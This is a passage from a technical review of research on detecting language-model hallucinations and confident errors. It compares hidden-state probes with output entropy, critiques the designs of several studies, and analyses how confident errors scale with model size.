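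Kossen and colleagues then used these probes to detect wrong answers. On familiar tasks, they performed about as well as probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, with average AUROC differences of under 0.03. On tasks absent from training, they did better by 0.02 to 0.11. This may be because a probe trained on correctness learns which subjects the model is weak in, and that pattern may not hold on other tasks. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either probe on new tasks. A hidden state therefore contains information that predicts how much the model's answers would vary, which the entropy of one token does not give. But the probe's training labels come from the model's outputs, so if the model repeats a wrong answer ten times, the example is labeled as having low variation.

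### Reading the token that contains the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer freely and asked which token a probe should read. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", most earlier methods would use the last token or an average over the response, while Orgad's team used the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives AUROCs for two chat models on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and mathematics problems. The output measure is the lowest token score in either the whole response or the answer alone.

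| Detector | Mistral 7B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, whole response | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Output, answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe, answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Both the probe and the output measure work better when read at the right token. For Llama on trivia, the best probe leads the whole-response measure by 0.09 but the same measure at the answer tokens by only 0.04. Studies that compare a well-placed probe with entropy measured at the wrong tokens will exaggerate how much hidden states add. In the third row, a probe at the end of the question did as well as the better output measure on Mistral's trivia answers, although no answer existed yet. The probe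 must have been predicting whether the model would get the question right, not detecting whether a particular answer was correct.

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers per trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of responses. Probes identified questions with more than ten distinct answers at an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the pattern closest to confident error. Although the probes were distinguishing one pattern from all the others rather than wrong answers from right ones, the results suggest that hidden states reflect uncertainty more clearly than consistent error.

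In another experiment, the probe chose one of the 30 answers to each question. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the usual decoding methods for some groups of questions, including some that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. A probe that detected only a question's difficulty could not have done this, because all 30 answers were to the same question. However, probes trained on one kind of task rarely beat the output measure when Orgad's team tested them on another.

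### The 196-question test

After testing geometric margin, the distance to the nearest stored centre, on their planted codes, Liang and colleagues tested it on facts that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had learned in pretraining. They removed the adapter and asked the model 120 questions about national capitals, 40 about official languages and 36 about continents. It answered 149 correctly and 47 incorrectly.

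| Measure | Correct (average) | Incorrect (average) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 44.7 | 87.5 | 1.000 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.16 | 2.56 | 0.622 |
| Linear probe | | | 0.809 |

A threshold on margin could catch all 47 errors and keep all 149 correct answers, while a threshold on entropy that caught every error could keep only 16 correct answers. The paper concludes that pretrained models store facts in the same geometric form as the planted codes.

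The perfect score comes partly from the design of the test. Suppose the model answers correctly for France and incorrectly for Palau. The experimenters average the hidden states from three wordings of the France question and store the result as a centre, but they store nothing for Palau because the model's answer was wrong. The test then compares the France question with a centre made from questions about France, while the nearest centre to the Palau question has to belong to another country. Questions about the same country usually give similar hidden states, whether or not the model knows the answer, so France gets a low margin and Palau a high one. The same happens for every correct and incorrect answer in the set.

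Averaging may add to the effect. Suppose the hidden states for the three France wordings are at distance s from one another, and the Palau state is also at distance s from each of them. These distances don't distinguish Palau from the France wordings. But each France state is 0.58s from the average of the three, while the Palau state is 0.82s from it. If the test question used one of the three wordings, margin would separate France from Palau because of the averaging alone.

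A simple control would be to pick 149 of the 196 questions at random, label them "correct" and build centres for those. If margin still separated them from the other 47, it would not be measuring knowledge.

Liang and colleagues tested questions that had no centres of their own. They built centres only from questions about capitals, and also trained a small network on those questions to predict margin directly from a hidden state.

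| Test questions | Margin from capital centres | Trained network | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 0.171 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continents | 0.528 | 0.620 | 0.512 |
| Both together | 0.849 | 0.887 | 0.670 |

On languages, margin is far worse than guessing, because correct answers usually lay further from the capital centres than wrong ones did. The recovery to 0.849 on both sets together is misleading, because margin was mainly separating language questions from continent questions. Pairs of an error and a correct answer average 0.171 within languages and 0.528 within continents, so pairs with one question of each kind must average more than 0.849. The model presumably did much better on one kind than the other.

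The network and entropy both score perfectly on languages, and the network leads by 0.620 to 0.512 on continents, so most of its lead on the combined set, where it scores 0.887, must also come from pairs that mix the two kinds of question. The network's perfect score on languages shows that it learned something more general than distances to particular capitals, but the test gives little evidence that hidden states improve on entropy within one kind of question.

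Even the linear probe's AUROC of 0.809 is hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues report 115 correct answers to the 120 questions about capitals, which leaves 34 correct answers to the other 76 questions. With those counts, a rule that flagged every question not about a capital as unknown would have an AUROC of 0.83, higher than the probe's. Other percentages they report fit 53 correct answers to those 76 questions instead, which would reduce the rule's AUROC to 0.57. Until that discrepancy is resolved, it is unclear whether the probe's lead over entropy reflects knowledge of individual facts or just the type of question.

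Liang and colleagues also tried TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They counted an answer as right only if it contained one of the listed correct answers. The model got 59 right by this count, though some of the other 758 answers may have been right in different words. With centres built from the 59 correct answers, margin had an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.656 for entropy and 0.689 for a linear probe. As in the 196-question test, margin had an advantage because only correct answers had their own centres. With centres from capitals, its AUROC was 0.476, no better than guessing. The researchers attribute the weaker results to misconceptions that the model has learned as firmly as facts.

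### Two averages do most of the work

Fitting a readout on some questions and testing it on others avoids the problem with margin. Cho and colleagues did this in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They paired each TruthfulQA question with one of its listed correct or incorrect answers, ran the pair through the model, and read the hidden state at the last token. They kept all answers to a question together in either the training or the test data. Linear probes reached AUROCs from 0.80 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 in Llama-3.2-3B.

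They then replaced the probe with a simpler method. Using the labels, they reduced each hidden state to between two and eight dimensions, averaged the correct and incorrect answers separately, and scored each new answer by which average was nearer. In nine models this came within 0.02 of the trained probe. The method resembles geometric margin, but it uses two centres in total instead of one for every known fact, and neither comes from the test questions. Splitting each class into two or three clusters made the results slightly worse. Even without reducing the dimensions, the difference between the two averages gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91.

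Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found much the same in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, again with answers that the models had not written. If μ_0 is the average hidden state for factual answers and μ_1 the average for hallucinated ones, their mean shift is

δ = μ_1 − μ_0

Scoring answers by their position along δ gave an average AUROC of 0.834. The two groups' averages are 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along this direction, which would give an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.87 if both groups followed bell curves of equal width. Logistic regression on all the coordinates, with a penalty on large weights, reached 0.952. None of 12 more complex probes did better, and a network with 256 hidden units came within 0.002.

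There is a standard reason why extra complexity would not help. Suppose the hidden states in both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the coordinates vary together. The best possible classifier then scores an answer with a single dot product, w · h, where

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Logistic regression fits this form of score, so a deeper network can't separate the classes any better. The matrix Σ also explains how the other coordinates raise the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952. If one coordinate is a signal plus noise and a second is the same noise alone, the second has the same average in both classes and is useless by itself, but subtracting it from the first leaves only the signal. With about 4,000 coordinates, Σ has some eight million distinct entries, too many to estimate accurately from a few thousand examples, so the penalty on large weights is important. Without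 it, the AUROC was 0.928. An unnecessarily flexible probe can lose accuracy in the same way, and a network like the one Azaria and Mitchell used scored 0.919.

When Lee and colleagues removed δ from the hidden states, detection fell to 0.499. This drop is weak support for their claim that the mean shift is necessary, because a linear probe would fail this way on any data. Removing δ makes the two class averages equal, and logistic regression can then do no better than give every answer the same score. The better evidence is that the 256-unit network gained almost nothing over logistic regression, even though it could have used differences in spread or shape.

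Both studies compared hidden states with output measures on the same answers. The hidden-state column uses a linear probe in every row except the second, which uses distance to the two class averages.

| Study and questions | P(True) | Entropy | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues: TruthfulQA, four models | 0.44–0.64 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Cho and colleagues: SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, Qwen2-7B | 0.93–0.95 | | 0.91–0.97 |
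| Lee and colleagues: TruthfulQA, three models | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Lee and colleagues: HaluEval dialogue, three models | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Lee and colleagues: FaithDial dialogue, three models | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The second row covers ordinary questions about science, common sense and encyclopedia facts, where hidden states have no clear advantage over asking the model. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and claim superiority only on misconceptions. A model that has learned the misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia will tend to put a high probability on "True" when asked about it. Their semantic entropy scores on TruthfulQA were low, at 0.55 to 0.60, and stronger output baselines might narrow the gap.

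This design puts entropy at a particular disadvantage because the models did not write the answers. A model's certainty about the next token in someone else's sentence is not the confidence it would have had in its own answer. The design also raises doubts about the hidden-state results. In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues collected 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 447 of them factual and 370 hallucinated. Probes on the dataset's ready-made answers reached an AUROC of 0.943, but the mean shift computed from those answers reached only 0.477 on the model's own answers. The mean shifts for the ready-made answers and the model's own answers were nearly perpendicular.

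So a direction that separates true from false text may not separate a model's own correct answers from its hallucinations. Hidden states still carry some information about a model's own errors, since the probes that Orgad's team trained on models' own answers reached 0.83 to 0.85 on trivia. Those figures are well below 0.95, but they are more relevant to someone monitoring a chatbot.

### Does the signal depend on what the model knows?

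*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared a single direction with a full linear probe on facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B knew to different degrees. The data were pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." The full stop gives both sentences the same last token. When Vicidomini left it out, the last token was the answer itself, and differences between the answer words contaminated the measurement. Truth could then be predicted slightly better than chance from the input vectors, before any layer had run, with an average AUROC of 0.534 across six models.

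| Sentences | Pairs | Single direction | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts the model can state | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact, with many obscure facts | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini interprets the first two rows as an effect of knowledge, with truth concentrated along one direction for familiar facts and more spread out for obscure ones. But the gap between the two readouts grows only from 0.051 to 0.062, and the sets differ in more than familiarity. The much larger gap in the last row suggests that a single direction works poorly for a mixture of subjects.

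The drop in the full probe's AUROC from 0.989 to 0.854 fits the idea that hidden states separate true from false better when the model knows the fact. But when Vicidomini asked the model to complete 200 of the CounterFact sentences, it gave the right answer for only 32%. If a probe separated true from false perfectly for that 32% and guessed on the rest, its AUROC would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.68², or about 0.77. Because the full probe scored higher than this, it must pick up something about facts the model did not produce. That could be plausibility, such as a match between a person's name and a native language, or knowledge that the model failed to express in its completions.

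### Answers a model ranks first but never produces

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measured unexpressed knowledge by how often correct answers scored higher than incorrect ones. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They compared a linear probe with three output scores: the probability of producing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

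The probe ranked answers better than every output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, it measured 40% more knowledge than the best output score, from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma. P(True) was always the best of the three output scores. Using only the answer's probability would have made the probe's advantage look larger, especially for Llama.

One question put to Gemma was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

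| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of producing the answer ranks the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight. "Volvo Buses" did not appear once in 1,000 samples. But the probe gives every answer a probability below 0.5, so a monitor with that threshold would reject both correct ones. Ranking the answers to one question is a different task from detecting errors across many questions. The example also favors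 the probe, because both correct answers repeat a word from the question.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given the correct answer a probability below 1%. A random ranking would put the correct answer first one time in six if there were five distinct wrong answers, and one time in 201 if there were 200, so the strength of the result depends on how varied the samples were.

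Gekhman and colleagues' training method makes it unlikely that their probe learned only to prefer probable answers. Their correct examples were the model's top answers, and their incorrect ones were sampled at high temperature, which makes improbable answers more common. A probe that had learned only to prefer probable answers would rank an answer the model never produces near the bottom.

The practical gain was smaller. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sample the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised this to 23.7%. Perfect selection from the same samples would have reached 44.3%, so the probe often failed to pick a correct answer that was available. When the correct answer was added to any set of samples that lacked it, the probe's selections were right 32.0% of the time.

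### What a correlation can establish

A high AUROC on new questions shows that a hidden state contains information related to correctness and that a simple calculation can extract it. This may be enough for a monitor if the questions it is used on resemble those in its training data. How to interpret the information depends on which answers the study compares. When the answers belong to different questions, a probe can succeed by detecting that a question is obscure or that the model is uncertain. Gekhman and colleagues make this point about earlier work, and add that recognising a wrong answer does not imply knowing the right one. Comparing answers to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation, but a probe could still rely on the wording and plausibility of the answers.

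A low probe score is also ambiguous because it rules out only a particular readout at a particular position. The information may still be available elsewhere. For Mistral's trivia answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.71 at the end of the response and 0.85 at the answer tokens, so testing only the end of the response would have underestimated what the network had computed.

Probing also does not show whether the network uses the information. The mean shift, for example, could affect the choice of words or be just a by-product of processing familiar text. To tell which, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answers change.

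Confident errors also have little effect on a probe's overall AUROC when they are rare. Suppose they make up 5% of a model's errors, and a probe ranks them against correct answers no better than chance but ranks every other error above every correct answer. Its AUROC is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.975. A probe can therefore score highly while failing to detect the errors that entropy misses. To test whether hidden states help with these errors, researchers have to score the probe on low-entropy answers alone.

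## Theory and measurements of confident errors as models grow

Confident errors are rare in small models and much more common in some larger ones. Liang and colleagues asked chat models of different sizes 1,500 questions from TriviaQA and counted an answer as confident if its entropy was below the usual cut-off of 0.1. By this measure, 0.3% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's wrong answers were confident, compared with 21.2% of Qwen2.5-14B's. They derive a formula for this share, the confident fraction, and argue that it rises because training widens the gap between the two highest logits. They also argue that as models grow, output confidence becomes less useful for separating known from unknown facts and hidden states become more useful.

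### A formula for the confident fraction

The derivation starts by relating entropy to the logit gap. With only two candidate tokens, entropy falls below 0.1 nats once the gap passes about 3.9. In a real model, tens of thousands of other tokens also hold a little probability, which raises the entropy. Liang and colleagues found that the gap then has to reach about 5.0. The confident fraction C is the share of wrong answers with a gap above 5.0.

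To calculate that share, they assume that the gaps on wrong answers follow an exponential distribution, in which small gaps are common and large ones progressively rarer. If the mean gap is Δ̄, the share of gaps above any value x is exp(−x/Δ̄). Setting x to the threshold c gives

C = exp(−c / Δ̄)

The mean gap on Qwen2.5-0.5B's wrong answers was 0.86, so the formula predicts a confident fraction of exp(−5/0.86), or 0.3%, which matches the observed one. Qwen2.5-14B had a mean gap of 3.01, so the formula predicts 19%, close to the observed 21.2%. The mean gap grew 3.5-fold, but the confident fraction grew about 70-fold, because a gap of 5 is far out in the tail of the small model's distribution.

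Each step is an approximation. Entropy depends on more than the top two logits. If one other token's logit is 5 below the top token's, entropy is 0.04 nats, but if ten are, it is 0.38. The threshold therefore varies between models, from 4.6 to 6.8. The exponential distribution is also approximate. A standard statistical test rejects it for Qwen2.5-0.5B (p = 0.002) and Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.0006), but not for Qwen2.5-14B (p = 0.09), where the test had less power because the model made only 480 errors. The departures are modest, with the standard deviation of the gaps 1.06 to 1.24 times their mean, compared with 1 for an exact exponential.

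The close match for the two Qwen models also depends on the choice of c. When Liang and colleagues fitted c to all their data, they got 5.87, which would predict 0.1% and 14%. The formula predicts better with each model's own threshold. With those thresholds, the predicted logarithm of C averaged 0.96 times the observed one across 21 combinations of model and question set, with an r² of 0.88. The three combinations missing from this comparison all involve SmolLM2, a family that made almost no confident errors.

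The formula relates two summaries of the output, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence about hidden states. It also doesn't include model size, which enters only through the further claim that the mean gap grows with size.

### Does the gap grow with model size?

Liang and colleagues claim that the mean gap grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, and that training drives it up "without bound". They take the exponent from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, who studied a small "student" network learning to match the probabilities of a fixed "teacher". When the teacher puts most of its probability on a few tokens, the student needs widely spread logits to match it. Let β be the standard deviation of the student's logits and τ the training time. The pressure to spread the logits further weakens as they spread,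 in proportion to 1/β², so

dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², which gives β ∝ τ^(1/3)

Doubling the spread therefore takes eight times as much training.

This result concerns training time, not model size. Liang and colleagues extend it to size by assuming that developers train larger models for proportionally longer, which is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. Developers often don't do this. For example, every model in the open-weight Pythia family was trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

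The cube-root growth is also temporary, because it holds only while the student's logits are much less spread out than the teacher's. Liu and colleagues, whose paper is the source for the cube-root law, measured the spread of the logits in saved checkpoints of Pythia models. It grew with an exponent close to one third and then stopped growing, although the loss kept falling. They attribute the later progress to changes in the direction of the weights instead of their size, and note that Pythia's training included a substantial penalty on large weights. They measured the spread of all logits on ordinary text, which may not track the top-two gap on wrong answers.

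The direct evidence is mixed. Within the Qwen2.5 family, a cube-root curve fits the mean gaps well (r² of at least 0.94). In the Falcon3 family, cube-root growth from 1 to 10 billion parameters would have multiplied the gap by 2.15, but the gap grew by a factor of only 1.7 on TriviaQA and 1.6 on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

### Shares, counts and calibration

The next table gives the results by model. "Fraction" is the percentage of wrong answers that were confident, and "rate" is the percentage of all questions that got a confident wrong answer.

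| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | Fraction | Rate | NQ-Open accuracy | Fraction | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 21.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Falcon3-1B | 25.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 17.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 40.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3-3B | 30.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
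| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.2 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 19.5 | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| Falcon3-7B | 54.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 24.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 26.9 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.9 | 20.2 | 6.1 | 31.2 | 11.9 | 8.2 |
| Falcon3-10B | 61.6 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.0 | 21.2 | 6.8 | 34.1 | 27.1 | 17.9 |

Larger models make fewer errors overall. In a wider set of 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues found that the error rate was proportional to N^(−0.27), where N is the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in size removed nearly half of the errors. The confident fraction tends to rise with size, but size predicts it poorly across families. On TriviaQA, the three models with about 7 billion parameters had confident fractions of 2.5%, 7.1% and 20.2%. Falcon3-10B's was 6.4%, lower than Qwen2.5-7B's.

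The fraction of errors that are confident can rise without an increase in the number of confident errors. Qwen2.5-3B made 897 errors on TriviaQA, about 49 of them confident, and Qwen2.5-7B made 675, about 48 confident. The fraction rose from 5.5% to 7.1% only because the larger model made fewer unconfident errors. Over the whole Qwen range, the number of confident errors did increase, from about 4 to about 102. Liang and colleagues summarise this as the rate of undetectable errors growing to about 18% at 14 billion parameters. That figure is for NQ-Open, and the rate on TriviaQA was 6.8%.

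The fraction of errors made with high confidence can rise even when models are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a small calibrated model answers 100 questions, assigning 98% confidence to 10 answers and 20% to the other 90. On average, it makes 0.2 confident errors and 72 others, so the fraction is 0.3%. A larger calibrated model assigns 98% confidence to 80 answers and 50% to the other 20. On average, it makes 1.6 confident errors and 10 others, so the fraction is 14%. The larger model's confidence is no less reliable than the smaller model's, but it is high more often.

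The rate is better evidence of overconfidence. An entropy below 0.1 nats requires a top probability of at least 0.98, so if a calibrated model answered in single tokens, at most 2% of its confident answers would be wrong. For Qwen2.5-14B, at least 9% of confident answers on TriviaQA and at least 34% on NQ-Open were wrong. These are minimums because they count every correct answer as confident.

Part of this excess may have other causes. The entropy covers only one token, and an answer can start with a predictable word or a common first name and go wrong later. Faulty answer keys would also add to the excess, because they would mark some confident correct answers as wrong. If 2% of TriviaQA's questions had faulty keys, they could account for almost a third of Qwen2.5-14B's confident errors.

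The two scaling laws also imply that the rate of confident errors will eventually stop rising. If the mean gap grows as N^(1/3) and the error rate falls as N^(−0.27), the rate of confident errors rises only while c/(3Δ̄) is greater than 0.27. With c = 5, it peaks when the mean gap reaches 6.2 and the confident fraction is about 44%. On TriviaQA, the Qwen2.5 family would reach this peak at roughly 120 billion parameters, but this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, and neither law is likely to hold exactly that far.

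### Detecting the confident errors

To find out whether hidden states help where entropy fails, Liang and colleagues trained linear probes on answers with higher entropy and tested them on confident ones. The probes had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.54 for entropy. Hidden states therefore did better than entropy on confident answers, which overall AUROCs cannot show. The probes had to generalise from unsure answers to confident ones, so training them on confident errors might have raised their score.

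However, the comparison puts entropy at a disadvantage. Selecting only answers with entropy below 0.1 removes nearly all the variation that entropy could use to rank them, so a score near 0.5 is almost inevitable. A comparison with other output measures, such as repeated sampling or a probe on the full list of logits, would have been more informative.

Liang and colleagues read the AUROC of 0.75 as a sign that about 25% of confident errors leave no trace in the hidden states. But AUROC does not convert into a share of errors this way. If a probe ranked some errors above every correct answer and the rest at random, an AUROC of 0.75 would mean that half of the errors were ranked at random. A linear probe at one layer also can't show that an error leaves no trace anywhere in the network.

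### A toy network that grows wider

The claim that the internal signal improves with model size rests mainly on a toy experiment. Liang and colleagues trained small networks of increasing width for 100,000 steps to memorise 500 identifier-code pairs, then tested them on 200 unseen identifiers. The table's margin ratio is the average geometric margin (distance to the nearest stored fact) for unseen identifiers divided by the average for trained ones.

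| Width | Accuracy | Entropy, trained | Entropy, unseen | Margin ratio | Confident fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 90% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1.2 | 52% |
| 32 | 78% | 0.49 | 0.14 | 5.6 | 67% |
| 64 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.06 | 43.8 | 88% |
| 128 | 62% | 0.41 | 0.02 | 103.9 | 96% |
| 256 | 55% | 0.26 | 0.004 | 152.5 | 99% |

As the networks widen, the distance from unseen identifiers to the stored facts grows relative to the distance for trained identifiers, while the networks' output confidence in made-up codes rises to nearly 100%. Liang and colleagues interpret this as confirming that width itself makes hidden states more informative and entropy less informative.

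The accuracy column casts doubt on that reading. Accuracy falls from 90% in the narrowest network to 55% in the widest, which has 139 times as many parameters. Memorising 500 pairs should be easier for a larger network, so the training setup probably didn't suit the wide networks. Larger language models, by contrast, make fewer errors. The column probably gives accuracy on trained pairs. If so, the widest network gets nearly half of those pairs wrong even though the hidden states for them stay close to the stored centres. A low margin would then show that the network had trained on the identifier, but not that it could recall the code.

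In these toy networks, average entropy is lower for unseen identifiers than for trained ones at every width, and 65 times lower at width 256. A detector that flagged low entropy might therefore work well on them. In the language model with 1,600 planted codes, however, entropy was higher for untrained identifiers. Because the toy networks reverse the relation between entropy and knowledge, they are weak evidence about how that relation changes in language models.

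### What the output layer preserves

Liang and colleagues also claim that the output layer "systematically erases" the information in hidden states. But the full list of logits usually determines the final hidden state, because there are far more tokens than coordinates. If U is the matrix with one row of output weights per token, the logits are z = Uh. Unless the hidden state can move in some direction without changing any logit, the solution is

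h = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀz

The output probabilities are generally enough to recover the final hidden state too, because the log ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Every linear probe on that state therefore has an exact equivalent that reads the logits, so it cannot outperform the best linear probe on the logits.

Entropy reduces all the logits to one number, so it can hide a difference that a single token's logit shows. In the example with two stored facts, the hidden states (−3, 1) and (−3, 8) gave the digits 4 and 7 the same logits, 3 and −3, although only the first state came from a known fact. A third token with output weights (1, −1) would have a logit of −4 for the known fact and −11 for the unknown one. Entropy would still be about 0.02 nats in both cases, but the third token's probability would be about 1 in 1,100 for the known fact and 1 in 1.2 million for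 the unknown one. A monitor that recorded this probability could tell the two apart without access to the hidden state.

In practice, the hidden state can only be recovered imperfectly from the logits. Many models rescale it to a standard length before the output layer, so the logits don't reveal its original length, and rounding can blur directions that barely affect the logits. A monitor may also receive only the few most likely tokens. These limits are good reasons to read hidden states directly, but they are different from a loss of information in the output layer.

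Earlier layers and other token positions may hold more information than the final hidden state, because the network computes that state from them and can discard information in the process. In the adapter that Liang and colleagues examined layer by layer, geometric margin worked much better a few layers before the end than at the last layer, which seems to support this. However, logistic regression on the same adapter's hidden states, apparently from the last layer, did far better than margin did at that layer. The last layer probably still held the distinction, but in a form that distance to the nearest centre no longer captured.

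### Limited memory and confident false positives

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give a reason for confident errors that doesn't depend on growing logits. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as phone numbers, scattered at random through a vast set of plausible claims. A model stores some information about the facts in its weights and gives every claim a score x between 0 and 1. The penalty is −ln x for a fact and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact. The problem is to find scores that keep the average penalty low for both facts and non-facts while using as little memory as possible.

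One might expect a model with too little memory to forget some facts or to give doubtful claims middling scores. The theorem rules out both for an optimal model. When facts are a vanishingly small share of the claims, the best solution gives every fact the same high score, gives a fraction q of the non-facts exactly that score too, and gives all other non-facts zero. The memory required is

log₂(1/q) bits per fact

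A counting argument explains the formula. It uses a long numbered list of random sets, each containing a fraction q of all claims. Each set has a qⁿ chance of containing all n facts, so a search would take about 1/qⁿ sets to find one that does. Writing down that set's number takes about n·log₂(1/q) bits. A model that stores this number can accept every fact, but it also accepts the other claims in the set.

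With 5 bits per fact, q is 1/32. If training gives facts and non-facts equal weight, the best high score is 1/(1 + q), or 0.97, so the model assigns 97% confidence to every fact and to one non-fact in 32. With 10 bits per fact, it assigns 99.9% confidence to every fact and to one non-fact in 1,024. Eliminating false positives takes many more bits. For example, picking out 10,000 random 13-digit numbers exactly would take about 31 bits per number.

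Guo and Li tested the theory on two-layer transformers with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters, which had to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The scores for non-facts had a tail that extended away from zero and overlapped the scores for facts. When training put more weight on facts, the networks accepted more false claims. In a second test, they trained adapters on Qwen3.5-2B to recognise 10,000 random identifiers or real book numbers (ISBNs). The information in the scores came within 14% to 22% of the theoretical minimum for the penalties achieved. Pretraining on real text did not noticeably improve the trade-off.

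The theorem also limits probes. A threshold on the model's score cannot separate facts from non-facts with the same score. A probe's output also depends on the weights and the question, so the probe faces the same trade-off between missed facts and false positives. It can beat the model's own score only if the weights hold information about the facts that the score does not use, or if the probe adds memory. Geometric margin adds a lot of memory because it stores 1,600 centres of 2,048 numbers each.

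The theorem shows why a well-trained model can make confident errors, but it doesn't explain why their share rises as models grow. A larger model may have more memory for each fact, which would reduce false positives and fits the falling error rates. In the theorem's optimal solution, however, every false positive is as confident as a fact regardless of the model's size, while the measured shares of confident errors start near zero and reach 27%. Trivia questions differ from the theorem's setting because many have answers that a model can partly guess, and because the model has to produce an answer instead of judging one.

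### Ordinary text and the effect of chat training

All the models in the table of confident errors are chat models, which developers tuned to follow instructions after pretraining. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the opposite problem in base models, which lack this tuning. They compared the entropy of a model's generated text with its log loss on human text, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the words people wrote. The two should match if the model is as uncertain as its errors warrant. In base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, entropy was too high, and the excess grew as the generated text got longer.

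Model size had little effect on the mismatch for encyclopedia articles and stories. Even in the newer families, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced it by only about a quarter. Instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss, and it left the largest Qwen2.5 models with too little entropy. Since tuning often had a stronger effect on larger models, it may account for part of the rise in confident errors. Cao and colleagues caution that this pattern did not hold in every family, and long passages are a different test from short factual answers. Counting confident errors in the base versions of the same models would show how much tuning contributes.

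Base models are also well calibrated on individual tokens, at least on average. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to improve the predictions of 45 public checkpoints by adjusting their probabilities without looking at the context. The best corrections lowered log loss by less than 0.34%. A simple adjustment of the top token's probability lowered it by 0.022% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.001% for Qwen2.5-72B. These results show no sign that larger base models have less reliable confidence on ordinary web text, but an average over all tokens could still hide serious overconfidence on the few that state obscure facts.

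In one test from the same study, hidden states did worse than entropy. The task was to predict how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of a stronger reference model, a distance used to estimate what the model had failed to learn. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared entropy, a linear probe on hidden states, and the disagreement between two or three similar models. They scored each by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. The results below are for the largest model tested in each family.

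| Family | Entropy | Hidden-state probe | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.265 | 0.100 | 0.351 |
| DataDecide | 0.127 | −0.083 | 0.273 |
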